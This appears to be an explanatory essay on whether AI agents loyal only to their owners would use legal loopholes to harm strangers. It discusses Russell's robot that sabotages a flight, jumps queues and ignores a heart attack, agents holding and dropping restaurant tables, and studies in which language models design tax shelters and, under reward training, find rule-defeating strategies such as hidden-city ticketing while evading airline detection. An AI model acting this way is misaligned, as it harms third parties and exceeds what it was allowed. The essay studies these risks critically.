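# Whether AI agents serving only their owner's interests exploit legal loopholes to harm third parties

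## What does it mean for an agent to serve only its owner, and what is a lawful harm?

An AI agent is software that takes actions to carry out tasks for a person, whereas a chatbot only produces text. In late 2026 people use agents to book tables, buy goods, write complaints and file forms. Most of these tasks affect someone else, such as a shopkeeper or another customer who wanted the same thing. An agent that considers only its owner's interests has a reason to take any lawful step that benefits the owner, however much it harms those other people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in 2019, and it has become a practical concern now that companies offer agents to the public.

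### The agent, its owner and everyone else

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) distinguishes language models from agents by what happens after the user types a request. A language model writes something, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent takes an open-ended goal, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as a search engine or a web browser, under little human supervision. Kolt's opening example is Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. It could order groceries, book flights and reserve restaurant tables by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser.

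Restaurant booking has since become an ordinary use of AI agents. Diners can use the booking platform Resy inside ChatGPT to find and reserve tables at its US restaurants, and OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Yelp, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now help secure your spot at a restaurant* (2026). Madikane (2026) announced in *Booking restaurants in South Africa has just got easier with AI* that Google offers agentic booking through its search engine in South Africa. A sought-after table is also a useful example because only one party can have it.

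The owner, whom lawyers call the principal, is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The maker is the company that builds the agent and usually runs it. A third party is anyone else affected by what the agent does. When an agent takes the last table on a Friday, the third parties are the other diners who wanted it and the restaurant, which may also be worse off. *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026) reports a complaint from a co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled. The agent itself is not held responsible for what it does. OpenTable's *Terms of Use*, for example, treat anything an AI agent does on the site as the user's own act.

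Courts have long dealt with human agents, who owe their principals a duty of loyalty under the common law of agency. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is sent to buy a hundred widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference, because everything the agent does in that role must benefit the principal. Riedl and Desai apply the same standard to software. A shopping agent would violate it by choosing an item at $450 over the same item at $425 because the agent's maker has a deal with the more expensive seller. An agent would also violate it by paying more for a phonograph because the seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the owner never mentioned.

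That second failure shows how demanding the standard is. It is also close to what "loyal agent" means here, which is an AI agent that gives weight to its owner's interests and none to anyone else's, except as a means of serving its owner. A loyal agent may be polite to a head waiter because rudeness could get its owner banned, but it gives the waiter's feelings no weight beyond that.

No agent on the market fits this description exactly. Makers have their own commercial interests, and they train their models to refuse many harmful requests. Riedl and Desai point out that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's. The loyal agent is a limiting case, and experiments are needed to find out how close real products come to it.

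Riedl and Desai conclude that makers should train agents to be loyal "except when the actions violate the law". This is a natural rule, and roughly the one that governs human agents. But if the law is the only limit on what an agent may do to strangers, their protection depends heavily on what the law allows.

### Three ways to get the table

Suppose a restaurant releases next month's tables at noon, and an agent's owner wants one for Friday at eight. The agent could break into the booking system and delete another diner's reservation. That is illegal, and the state can punish it whether or not the owner agreed to any terms. In Britain, ResDiary's *General Terms and Conditions of Service* cite the Computer Misuse Act 1990 against unauthorised use of its booking software. Less dramatic acts can be illegal too. A New York statute, published by the State Senate as *Unauthorized restaurant reservations*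 (2025), bars online services from listing or selling a restaurant's tables without its written agreement. The civil penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, and violations accrue daily for each restaurant.

The agent could also run a bot on a site that forbids bots. OpenTable bars users from using robots, scrapers or AI assistants to access, search or monitor its site without its permission. An owner who does so anyway has broken a private contract. The company can cancel the bookings or close the account, and Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* describes the same sanctions. The diner who missed the table is not a party to that contract, so they normally have no claim under it.

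The agent could also check for free tables faster than any human can, on a site that allows it. The Week's *It's not your imagination*, drawing on reporting in The New Yorker, described bots that query a booking app ten or even a hundred times a second, day and night. If the site permits this and no statute forbids it, a person who loses a table to the agent has suffered a lawful harm, which is a loss to a third party for which the law gives no claim and imposes no penalty.

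Which of these classes an act falls into depends on the rules of a particular place and time, so the same click can be classed differently under different rules. OpenTable bans AI assistants except for uses it authorises, and it announced in *Filling seats with smarter tech* that it was the first restaurant partner of OpenAI's Operator. Operator could therefore make a booking that would have broken OpenTable's rules if an unauthorised agent had made it. Permission to book does not necessarily cover checking the site a hundred times a second. Other companies have different rules. Yelp admits agents only under a paid licence, and Delta does not let them buy air tickets, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*.

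The line between breaching a contract and breaking the law is even less settled. Amazon sued Perplexity, a start-up whose agent shopped on Amazon's site for users against Amazon's wishes. A court ordered Perplexity to stop, an appeals court overturned the order in August 2026, and Amazon filed an amended suit. Until such cases end, an owner may not know whether ignoring a site's refusal breaks the law or only risks a closed account.

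### Loopholes, and why rules have them

Some lawful harms come from speed or skill, and others from loopholes. A loophole is a course of action that satisfies the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. *Loopholes*, by Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, examines how children use them. For example, a father tells his daughter to put the tablet down, and she puts it down on the table and goes on playing. In a survey of 260 parents, who reported on 425 children, 60% of the children used such tricks or had once done so, typically from the age of five or six. The appeal seems to be avoiding trouble, since 55 adults who judged short stories of this kind expected a child who used a loophole to get into less trouble than one who simply disobeyed.

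Bridgers and colleagues note that machines at the time did not deliberately misunderstand anyone. But the definition of a loophole does not require such intent. It depends on how the action fits the rule, whether a person or a machine finds the loophole.

Hidden-city ticketing is an example of a loophole that adults use. An airline may charge more for a flight from Boston to Chicago than for a ticket from Boston to Denver with a change of planes in Chicago. A traveller bound for Chicago buys the Denver ticket and leaves the airport at the stopover. She pays the posted price for her ticket but avoids the higher fare to Chicago. Many airlines now forbid this in their conditions of carriage, so their passengers breach their contract by doing it.

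The same thing can happen with restaurant tables. Suppose five restaurants each have their own booking page, and their only rule is that guests must cancel at least 30 minutes ahead, which is also the deadline in OpenTable's terms. An agent reserves Friday dinner at all five, lets its owner choose at the last moment, and cancels the other four 31 minutes before the meal. The agent has followed every restaurant's rule, but the rule was meant to give somebody else a chance at the table, and at that hour four tables may well stay empty. That is costly in a business with thin margins. A manager at the group behind the COTE steakhouses said in Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend* that normal profits are 5% to 10% and that no-shows on a quarter of bookings wipe out almost all of that. OpenTable also limits each user to one booking per mealtime,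 but five unconnected restaurants have no way to set such a limit across their separate booking pages.

A rule's purpose can be hard to establish, so people can disagree in good faith about whether something is a loophole. Weiss (2025) observes in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations* that New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act does not prohibit the sale or resale of reservations. It prohibits listing or selling them on a website or app without the restaurant's agreement, so a tout who sells tables by telephone appears to fall outside it. He has found a loophole if the legislators meant to end the resale trade, but not if they only meant to remove unauthorised marketplaces from the internet. Different legislators may also have voted for the same words with different aims.

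Rules leave gaps mainly because the people who write them cannot foresee every case. Riedl and Desai argue that in both software and law, listing every acceptable action or every constraint is impractical, and perhaps impossible, in any sufficiently complex setting. A restaurateur who wrote a cancellation rule for people booking by telephone had no reason to think about a diner who could hold five tables with no effort.

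Drafters can respond by writing broader rules, but a rule broad enough to catch every trick will also catch people nobody meant to stop. OpenTable's clause on bots, for example, ends by covering any "other automatic or manual device, process, or means" of accessing the site. Read literally, that includes a person using a web browser, who is allowed in only by the exception for authorised use. Most drafters therefore settle for wording that lets some tricks through. Courts can later close some of these gaps by reading a rule in light of its purpose, so relying on a loophole is somewhat risky.

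An owner's instructions also have gaps. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months from a $100,000 investment, without saying what the agent must not do. Agency law fills such gaps by requiring the agent to do what it can reasonably understand the owner to want, and the duty of loyalty covers whatever the instructions left out. This fills the gaps in the owner's favour. A loyal agent reads its owner's instructions generously, according to their purpose, but has no matching reason to read a restaurant's cancellation rule that way. The restaurant's purpose matters to such an agent only if ignoring it could end up hurting the owner.

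### Losses that the law leaves alone

The law constantly lets people suffer losses without a remedy, mostly on purpose. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees, and the judges held that they had no claim. Under the same principle today, a café that loses its customers, and perhaps its whole business, to a better café that opens across the road has no claim against the newcomer.

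If the newcomer had to compensate the old café, few people would open better ones, and customers would be worse off. One person's loss is also often another's gain. The diner who misses the Friday table is disappointed, but someone else eats there, and a court has no obvious reason to favor the first diner over the second. A lawsuit over a missed dinner would also cost far more than the dinner was worth. Even when someone was careless, common-law courts generally refuse claims for purely financial loss, unless the loss came with an injury or property damage or fits one of several exceptions. One reason is the worry that a single careless act could otherwise lead to endless claims.

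These laws developed around people, who tire, sleep and can use only one keyboard at a time. The law didn't need to cover a diner who was quick to book restaurant tables, because one person could take only so many.

Where the law does recognise a loss, one of two rules often decides whether the person responsible must pay. Under negligence, a person is liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. If an agent overloads a restaurant's computer and ruins it, the restaurant must show that the agent's owner or maker would have prevented this by taking reasonable care. Under strict liability, a person is liable for the harm whether or not they were careless, so the restaurant has to show only that the agent ruined the computer and what the damage cost.

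Strict liability is the tougher of the two rules on owners and makers, but it still requires a loss that the law compensates. The diner who was beaten by a faster agent has no such loss, so current law would give her nothing under either rule.

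## Why would a loyal assistant harm strangers by lawful means?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses an owner named Harriet and her robot, Robbie, to show how a "loyal AI" can go wrong. Harriet has an anniversary dinner at seven but has also agreed to meet the secretary-general at seven thirty. Robbie tells her not to worry, because he has arranged a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. The secretary-general apologises and offers lunch the next day, so Harriet keeps both appointments while the harm falls entirely on someone else.

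Sabotaging a flight is a crime, and so is stealing from online bank accounts, Russell's next example. He doubts that strict liability would prevent either, since Robbie would act undetectably. Even if somebody found a way to stop the outright crimes, he thinks Robbie would still behave badly. Robbie would cut in line at the supermarket checkout whenever he could. If a passer-by had a heart attack while Robbie was carrying the groceries home, Robbie would walk on so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. A person who did that would normally break no law in England, where strangers have no general duty to rescue each other, but German and French law punish it.

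### The argument step by step

Russell makes his case in a few sentences of ordinary prose. It has roughly these premises:

1. Robbie counts only Harriet's preferences when he chooses what to do.
2. The law leaves gaps, so many actions that benefit one person at other people's expense are legal.
3. Robbie finds more of these actions than a person would.
4. People mostly leave such actions alone, because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they lack the ingenuity to find the gaps.
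5. Robbie has neither of these limits.
6. A society can tolerate such actions when a few people take them occasionally, but not when machines take them on a large scale.

Russell concludes that life among loyal machines would become intolerable even if no one broke the law, and that legislatures would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to keep up. The argument also assumes that Harriet is indifferent to other people. If she were scrupulous and altruistic, Russell notes, Robbie would never delay the plane, because that would go against her preferences.

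The claim about gaps in the law rests on Russell's loophole principle. He argues that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, humans will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it. For example, a robot told to fetch the coffee without disabling its off-switch could leave the switch working but surround it with a moat full of piranhas. Russell's main evidence is tax law, which governments have failed to make free of loopholes for thousands of years.

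That evidence doesn't fully support the principle. Governments collect a great deal of tax under laws full of loopholes, partly because most taxpayers lack the time or advice to use them. But the argument requires only that agents find harmful lawful actions faster than legislators can forbid them. Many of these actions don't require a loophole because no rule covers them. For example, most legislatures have never regulated supermarket queues, so Robbie would usually have no rule to get around.

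### What the agent leaves out of its choice

Each action open to an agent brings its owner some benefit, *b*, and does some total harm, *h*, to everyone else. Suppose both are measured in the same unit, such as minutes. Let *S* be the set of actions the agent has thought of and *L* the set of lawful ones. A loyal but law-abiding agent picks the action in both *S* and *L* with the largest *b*, regardless of *h*.

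O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose a design close to this one, arguing that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law.

A better search makes *S* larger. The owner's benefit can't fall as a result, since the agent can still choose its old favourite. The harm can go up by any amount, as in this invented example of a shopping trip:

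| What the agent could do | Minutes saved for the owner | Minutes lost by others |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in line as usual | 0 | 0 |
| Shop at a quiet hour | 10 | 0 |
| Cut in ahead of six people | 12 | 12 |
| Put a helper in every line, then use whichever moves fastest | 13 | 60 |

An agent that has thought of only the top two options shops at a quiet hour and harms nobody. A slightly more inventive agent cuts in line. The most inventive agent makes other people lose an hour so that its owner gains one minute more than she would by cutting in line. A loyal agent chooses the option that benefits its owner most, however far the harm to others outweighs that benefit.

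Better search doesn't always increase the harm. If an agent discovered that the store delivers for free, it would prefer that to every option in the table, because it would save its owner the whole trip without delaying anyone. But there is still a general reason to expect more harm. An agent can benefit its owner by creating something useful or by taking something from someone else, and both add equally to *b*. If the amounts created and taken vary independently and over the same range across the agent's options, then on average half the benefit from the option it picks comes at other people's expense. As the agent finds options with larger benefits, it also takes more from other people.

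In that simple case, people as a whole are still better off, because the useful half grows too. They are worse off if the taking destroys more than it transfers, or if the agent has already made the useful improvements and has little left to find except ways of taking.

### Twelve minutes at the checkout

Suppose six people are waiting at a checkout, and the cashier needs two minutes per customer, including Robbie. Robbie saves Harriet twelve minutes by going straight to the front, but each of the six waits two minutes longer, which also adds up to twelve. If a minute of waiting is equally bad for everyone, this is an unfair transfer from the six to Harriet, but the seven of them together are no worse off.

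The total time the six people lose depends on how long Robbie's shopping takes. If he has a single carton of milk that takes twenty seconds, they lose two minutes in total while Harriet still saves twelve, which is a good reason to let someone with one item go first. If he has a full trolley that takes five minutes, they lose thirty. Robbie cuts in either way, because Harriet saves twelve minutes in both cases.

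Waiting also hurts some people more than others. Suppose a two-minute delay makes one of the six miss her bus, and the next one leaves in an hour. She loses an hour and the other five lose ten minutes in total, so other people now lose about seventy minutes for Harriet's twelve.

People take account of such differences when they judge queue-jumping, as Awad and colleagues (2022) found in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*. Their scenarios included a diabetic customer at a deli who urgently needed sugar, and airline passengers whose flights left in twenty minutes or in three hours. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) reports that the study had 403 participants. The scenarios varied in how long the person would hold up the line, how badly off they would be if they had to wait, and whether cutting in defeated the line's purpose. For instance, a customer who had already paid and got a rotten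 apple had arguably already waited his turn. The participants' judgements differed from case to case, and Awad and colleagues could not explain them by a simple rule, such as letting anyone cut in who isn't asking for the main service.

Even when everyone's time is worth the same, the effort people put into jumping and guarding the queue is a second kind of loss. The cashier serves one customer every two minutes, whatever order they stand in. If Robbie spends a minute looking for an opening and each of the six spends half a minute watching or arguing with him, they waste four minutes in total and nobody gets home any sooner. If the store hires a guard, its customers probably pay for him through higher prices.

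Queue-jumping also reduces trust. People in an orderly line can read their phones or go back for a forgotten item because they expect to keep their place. If robots keep pushing in, people will stand closer together and stop leaving the line. They may also stop letting others go ahead. A shopper who has heard several robots claim to be in a hurry has less reason to believe a woman who is about to miss her bus, so the queue stops helping the people who most need to hurry.

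These losses are small for a single trip, and rude people already cause some of them, but agents repeat the same choice far more often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how this happens with mistakes. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent keeps placing bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. In the book's example, it places forty before anyone looks. A deliberate policy repeats in the same way. If a maker sells an agent that cuts in whenever this benefits the owner, every copy will do so on every trip. At ten thousand trips a day like the one above, other shoppers would lose 2,000 hours daily.

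### Owners who care about other people

Few owners are as indifferent as Harriet. Russell models how much a person cares about someone else by defining her overall utility as her own well-being plus a "caring factor" times the other person's well-being. An agent serving all of Harriet's preferences therefore picks the action with the largest *b* − *c* × *h*, where *c* is her caring factor for strangers. She is indifferent if *c* is zero and values a stranger's minute as much as her own if *c* is one. A negative *c* describes what Russell calls a sadistic Harriet, who enjoys other people's losses and whose robot would look for ways to cause them.

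Robbie's behavior changes little if Harriet cares only slightly about strangers. In the queue where Harriet gains twelve minutes and the others lose twelve, he cuts in whenever *c*, the weight she gives a stranger's minute relative to her own, is below one. If *c* is a tenth, he cuts in unless the others would lose at least two hours.

Most people don't cut in line, even though hardly anyone values a stranger's time as highly as their own, so weighing one against the other can't be all that restrains them. They accept that people should wait their turn, or they would be ashamed to be seen pushing in. If Harriet feels this way, she has a preference about how she gets her groceries as well as how fast, and a Robbie who served all her preferences would respect it. But he would first have to learn it, and he couldn't do that from an instruction to get the groceries quickly.

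An agent can be indifferent to strangers even if its owner is not. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The operator wanted only the prices and may be horrified to learn of the slowdown.

Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic about cases like this. They argue that training language models to follow instructions also makes them better at inferring what users leave unsaid, so an agent with a harmless goal is increasingly unlikely to choose a plan that overtly harms anyone. This seems right for overt harm, since an agent that knows even a little about ordinary people will infer that Harriet doesn't want a plane sabotaged. Their argument is less reassuring about two-minute delays to strangers, because Harriet may never have thought about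 them.

An owner may also prefer not to know how an assistant gets its results. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating was profitable. They sought more cheating when they could give the machine a vague goal instead of spelling out the dishonest act.

Human agents can serve the same purpose. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose an agent to decide how much money to give away on their behalf. They tended to choose the agents who gave least, and donations fell.

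Other experiments point the other way. The paper that describes Hamman's experiment reports in its title that delegating to artificial agents made people more prosocial, in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people scored 0.53 on an index of prosocial behaviour when their partner had chosen to hand a decision to a language model and 0.55 when the model had taken over at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This experiment measured how people respond to someone else's delegation, so it bears only indirectly on how owners treat third parties. Together, the results don't show that delegation generally makes people callous, but they do suggest that a vague instruction is a bad sign, and instructions to an agent are usually about as vague as "get me a table".

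### Would a bad reputation stop Robbie?

A loyal agent avoids offending people when doing so could hurt its owner, so Robbie subtracts the expected damage to Harriet's reputation from her benefit. Suppose the neighbours' disapproval would be as bad for Harriet as losing thirty minutes. In a village shop where there is an even chance that somebody recognises Robbie, the expected loss is fifteen minutes, so he waits his turn. In a large city store where the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is three minutes, so he cuts in.

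The chance can be even lower online. In the price-monitoring example, the service provider sees the traffic but can't identify the account behind it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examines, but those people rarely received notice or had any way to challenge what the agent did.

The law of agency addresses part of this problem for human agents. Riedl and Desai explain that it encourages agents to disclose whom they act for, so that a third party can decide whether to do business with that person. They find that computer science has given this little attention because its usual model includes only the agent and its programmer or user. A restaurant that didn't know whose agent had held and then dropped its tables couldn't refuse that person next time.

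Reputation is least effective at preventing small losses spread over many people. Each of the six shoppers has lost two minutes and would need longer than that to find out who owns the robot. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, warn that assistants may put users ahead of non-users, especially when the risk of harm is diffuse. If disapproval did begin to hurt Harriet, Robbie could protect her name by shopping where nobody knows her, but the people in that queue would still be delayed.

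The maker's reputation may be a stronger restraint. A company whose robots were notorious for jumping queues would lose customers and attract regulators, so it has a reason to train them to wait. But robots trained this way would no longer be purely loyal to their owners. They would wait because of the maker's interests, and only when jumping the queue could embarrass the maker.

### How a servant, a concierge or a lawyer differs

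In his review *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson compares robots to the human servants rich people have always been able to send to wait in line for them. He argues that if nearly everyone had a robot, smart robot servants would cause no more cheating than smart human servants do, partly because the robots would police one another.

A human butler has a caring factor of his own, so he may refuse to push past an old man even when his employer tells him to hurry. Riedl and Desai also point out that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties when they misbehave, while software agents can't. In one of their examples, someone authorised to spend up to $100 on a delivery spends $150, and may have to pay the extra $50 himself. Butlers are also expensive. Harriet would need five of them to hold a place in five checkout lines, and twelve minutes of her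 time would have to be worth their wages.

A hotel concierge has a further reason for restraint, because he asks the same restaurants for tables every week for different guests. If he holds five tables for one guest and drops four at the last minute, he will have trouble finding a table for the next. A loyal agent serves only its owner, so it doesn't have this reason for restraint.

Lawyers are the closest human equivalent of a loyal agent. Clients pay them to find the most favourable lawful course, and nobody expects a tax lawyer to weigh what the treasury will lose. Societies accept this in court partly because the other side usually has a lawyer too, a judge decides between them, and courts can punish lawyers for baseless claims. The six people in the queue have neither a lawyer nor a judge. Lawyers also charge enough that few people hire one over a trivial matter, whereas a cheap agent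 can work as hard for its owner as a lawyer would, just to save them two minutes.

Hanson is right that partisan servants are nothing new, and Hamman's experiment suggests that people will pick ruthless ones when they can. But Hanson's comparison of AI agents to human servants works less well for small, frequent harms, because those are the harms that a human servant's scruples and wages do most to prevent.

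*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review on an effective altruism forum, raises the related question of why we permit people not to be altruistic if AI has to be. Part of the answer, in Russell's book, is that humans have rights that can conflict with a duty to act for others, and machines do not. We don't require people to sacrifice their lives for strangers, but we will require it of robots. A commenter on the review adds that we can decide what goes into a machine, while with people we can control only outside circumstances. Neither answer quite settles the matter, because the machine acts for an owner who does have rights. If people may spend an afternoon looking for bargains without thinking of other shoppers, a rule that forbids their agents to do the same needs further justification, and the best candidate is probably scale.

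Gabriel and Keeling say assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users. They accept that some partiality towards the user may be part of what makes something an assistant, but they call an agent misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours its user at society's expense. They leave open how to measure disproportion. They also discuss John Stuart Mill's harm principle, on which people may do as they wish unless they harm others. By harm they mean injuring people or setting back important interests in which those people have rights. A two-minute wait at the checkout does neither, so the principle gives little help in that case.

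### Which premise the argument depends on

A loyal agent would do some harm even without ingenuity or legal loopholes, so Robbie's ingenuity matters less than Russell suggests when he refers to innumerable loopholes. A Robbie no cleverer than the average shopper could still cut in line and walk past someone having a heart attack. Better drafting wouldn't prevent all lawful harm either, because even careful legislators deliberately leave many losses without a remedy. Ingenuity and loopholes do give the agent more ways to harm people, and they make the harm harder to predict.

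The argument depends on the agent being indifferent to other people. If Robbie gave their losses nearly as much weight as Harriet's gains, he would not use loopholes whose harm clearly exceeded their benefit, even if he knew every loophole in the law. Russell concludes that a loyal AI would have to consider other people's preferences too. The owner's indifference matters less. An agent that cares about strangers will refuse to do much of the harm even if Harriet is indifferent to them, and if the agent considers only the task, her kindness may not make strangers any better off.

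Russell's remark that people understand the underlying moral principles therefore needs a small correction, because understanding them would not be enough to stop a loyal agent from harming strangers. *When to Make Exceptions* examines how well language models account for human moral judgements, including judgements about cutting in line, and a model could become very good at predicting them. A loyal agent with that skill would know how angry the six shoppers would be and use this to estimate how likely they were to complain to the manager. If the risk to Harriet was low enough, it would still go to the front.

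## Do language models find and use loopholes when they are rewarded for results?

In 2019, Russell assumed, without experimental evidence, that a loyal robot would find more ways to benefit its owner within the law than a person would. In an early test in 2023, Murthy and colleagues asked language models to invent loopholes, and most of the models struggled. Newer models have designed tax shelters, found gaps in German law and worked around the rules on airline tickets. It is harder to tell whether they would do such things when nobody asks for a loophole, and who would be harmed if they did.

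### Asking a model for a tax shelter

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests whether language models can exploit tax law, Russell's main example. The paper collects 36 schemes for reducing American taxes. Most came from a list that the US tax authority publishes without the details, so that nobody can copy the schemes. An expert in tax law needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each one.

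Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave two models the relevant laws, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a strategy. An expert gave full marks only to strategies that worked under those laws, met the goal and made commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 11 of the 36 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. In it, an investment fund places two bets that cancel out, and times the payouts so that the taxpayer receives most of the loss while other investors receive most of the gain. The researchers searched court decisions and official documents for this scheme and did not find it.

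The researchers helped the models a lot by first picking out the relevant passages from hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law. Models were also bad at telling workable schemes from unworkable ones. When the researchers changed one step in each scheme so that it could no longer work, OpenAI's o3 still considered 12 of the 36 legally arguable, and Claude Sonnet 4 considered 20 arguable. An owner who relied on such advice could easily face a tax bill and a penalty. But the two models that wrote strategies date from 2024, and current models are much stronger, so 11 out of 36 probably understates what an owner could get today.

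*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) uses a language model only to translate legal rules from English into code. A conventional search program then tries many ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries and license a patent between them, and calculates the profit after tax. The researchers compared only plans that earned revenue in all the same countries, so the underlying business was the same and any large difference in profit must come from tax planning. The most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law. Further analysis recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used for about twenty years to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

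This demonstration used a known loophole, and the researchers had chosen which laws to include, so the program only had to combine them. Fratrič and colleagues report that even larger language models were not reliable enough at the translation. The approach still matters for Russell's argument, because a search program can try far more combinations than a tax adviser can.

A German project used language models to look for unknown loopholes in German law. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the project's claim that it found a substantial number of vulnerabilities, none of them previously recorded as far as its members know. They publish only the ones they think would do no serious harm, and they acknowledge that courts neutralize most exploits through interpretation.

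*Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes Sadler and Sherburn's tests of how well leading models find "legal zero-days". These are newly discovered flaws in the law that have immediate and serious effects on society and take a long time to fix. Few of the loopholes that a loyal shopping agent might use would qualify. For example, holding five restaurant tables and dropping four affects too few people, so tests for legal zero-days would not cover it.

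In all of these projects, people set out to find loopholes. The results show what an unscrupulous owner could get on request, which is worrying. But in Russell's example, Robbie delays a plane without Harriet asking him to, and these projects don't test whether an agent would look for loopholes unasked.

### Rules that change after every trick

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when they are rewarded for results and nobody mentions loopholes. Companies already train models this way, using reinforcement learning. A model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Models sometimes learn to raise the score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues noticed that laws and regulations resemble these scores,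 because their thresholds and exceptions only partly capture their purpose. They call it "societal hacking" when a trained model finds strategies that comply with a social rule but defeat its purpose.

Researchers built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are historical and cover subjects such as share trading by company insiders, bankruptcy and drug patents. In each, regulators or companies had found loopholes and later amended the rules to close them. The researchers restored the earlier rules and kept the amendments as an answer key.

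Another 20 rule systems are synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote them from a human example, with planted loopholes of ten general types. One type is a target that people can meet by manipulating what it counts, as when a school funded by its graduation rate gets rid of its weakest pupils. The last 20 move the synthetic ones to fictional settings, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, so a model can't pass them by recalling training data about real institutions.

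In each round of training, the model reads the rules, the scoring and a list of banned tricks, and writes six plans in ordinary prose. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acts as a simulator. It matches each plan to actions from a fixed list, works out their effects, and adds up the points. The model in training isn't shown the list of actions or the rules for their effects, so it can't simply try every combination.

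The points then determine the plan's reward, *R* = *η* + *q*. The value of *η* is 0 if the plan breaks a ban or is malformed, 0.5 if it is valid but scores no higher than the best plan so far, and 1 if it sets a new record. The value of *q* runs from 0 to 1, depending on the plan's rank among the valid plans in its group. A record-breaking plan can earn up to 2. A plan that breaks a ban gets no reward. The training compares each reward with the group's average and makes the better plans more likely.

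After each round, the researchers' program turns every successful exploit into a new ban, which the model reads in the next round, so a trick works only once and the model has to find another. The main experiment ran for ten rounds, or 60 plans per rule system, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download.

### What the trained model found

The results are reported as recall, the share of known amendments for which the model found the matching loophole, and precision, the share of the model's strategies that match a known amendment. Suppose regulators made ten amendments and the model came up with twenty strategies. If eighteen of those strategies each match an amendment, and together they cover six of the ten amendments, recall is 60% and precision is 90%.

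The actual figures on the historical rules were close to these, with recall of 61.25% and precision of 90.85%. So the model rediscovered over half of the loopholes that regulators later closed, and about nine in ten of its strategies were related to a known problem.

In one case the model acted for an airline passenger, who earned a point for every dollar saved and fifty points for arriving. It combined the hidden-city trick with advice on when to book, what luggage to take and how to avoid the airline's notice. This single plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key. That is impressive, but the measure can be generous, because a plan that mentions many things will match many amendments. For example, Liu and colleagues count the plan's advice to compare fuel surcharges as an attack on a gap in auditing, although careful travellers compare them anyway.

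The hidden-city trick also breaches many airlines' conditions of carriage. In the simulation, the airline could suspend the traveller's frequent-flyer account or take away her miles. The plan was to keep the account separate from the unusual bookings, which makes the two harder to connect. Some of what SocioHack counts as technically compliant is therefore closer to avoiding detection.

To see how much the training contributed, the researchers also tested three methods that leave the model unchanged, each with the same limit of 60 plans. In the first, the model wrote all the plans at once. In the second, it wrote them in rounds and read the growing list of bans. The third created new plans by combining and altering successful ones.

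| Method | Recall on historical rules | Recall on synthetic rules | Recall on fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Rounds with bans | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Breeding plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training by reward | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the historical rules, training beat the best alternative by only 7.5 percentage points. An untrained model that wrote 60 plans without feedback found more than half of the loopholes. Training did no better than the best alternative on the invented rules, and clearly worse on the fictional ones.

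Memory may explain part of this, because the historical loopholes come from news reports, forums and policy documents, and language models learn from such text. For example, a model trained on text about hidden-city ticketing can recall the practice without having to work it out. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because untrained models also found about half or more of the loopholes planted in the fictional worlds, which had no news reports to recall. These models could evidently find loopholes in unfamiliar rules before anyone rewarded them for it, at least when someone had planted the loopholes.

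A result more favourable to training is that models trained only on the historical rules did better on the invented ones than models trained on the invented rules. The best version beat direct training by more than 15 points on both sets and scored higher than every method in the table. Picking the best of several versions somewhat inflates the margin, but the result still suggests that practice on real regulations teaches a model something general about finding gaps, which is more serious than remembering old ones.

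The researchers repeated the training with four other downloadable models, which found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model. They report scores for these four only after training, so we can't tell how much the training added. They didn't test any closed models from leading companies, which power most commercial agents.

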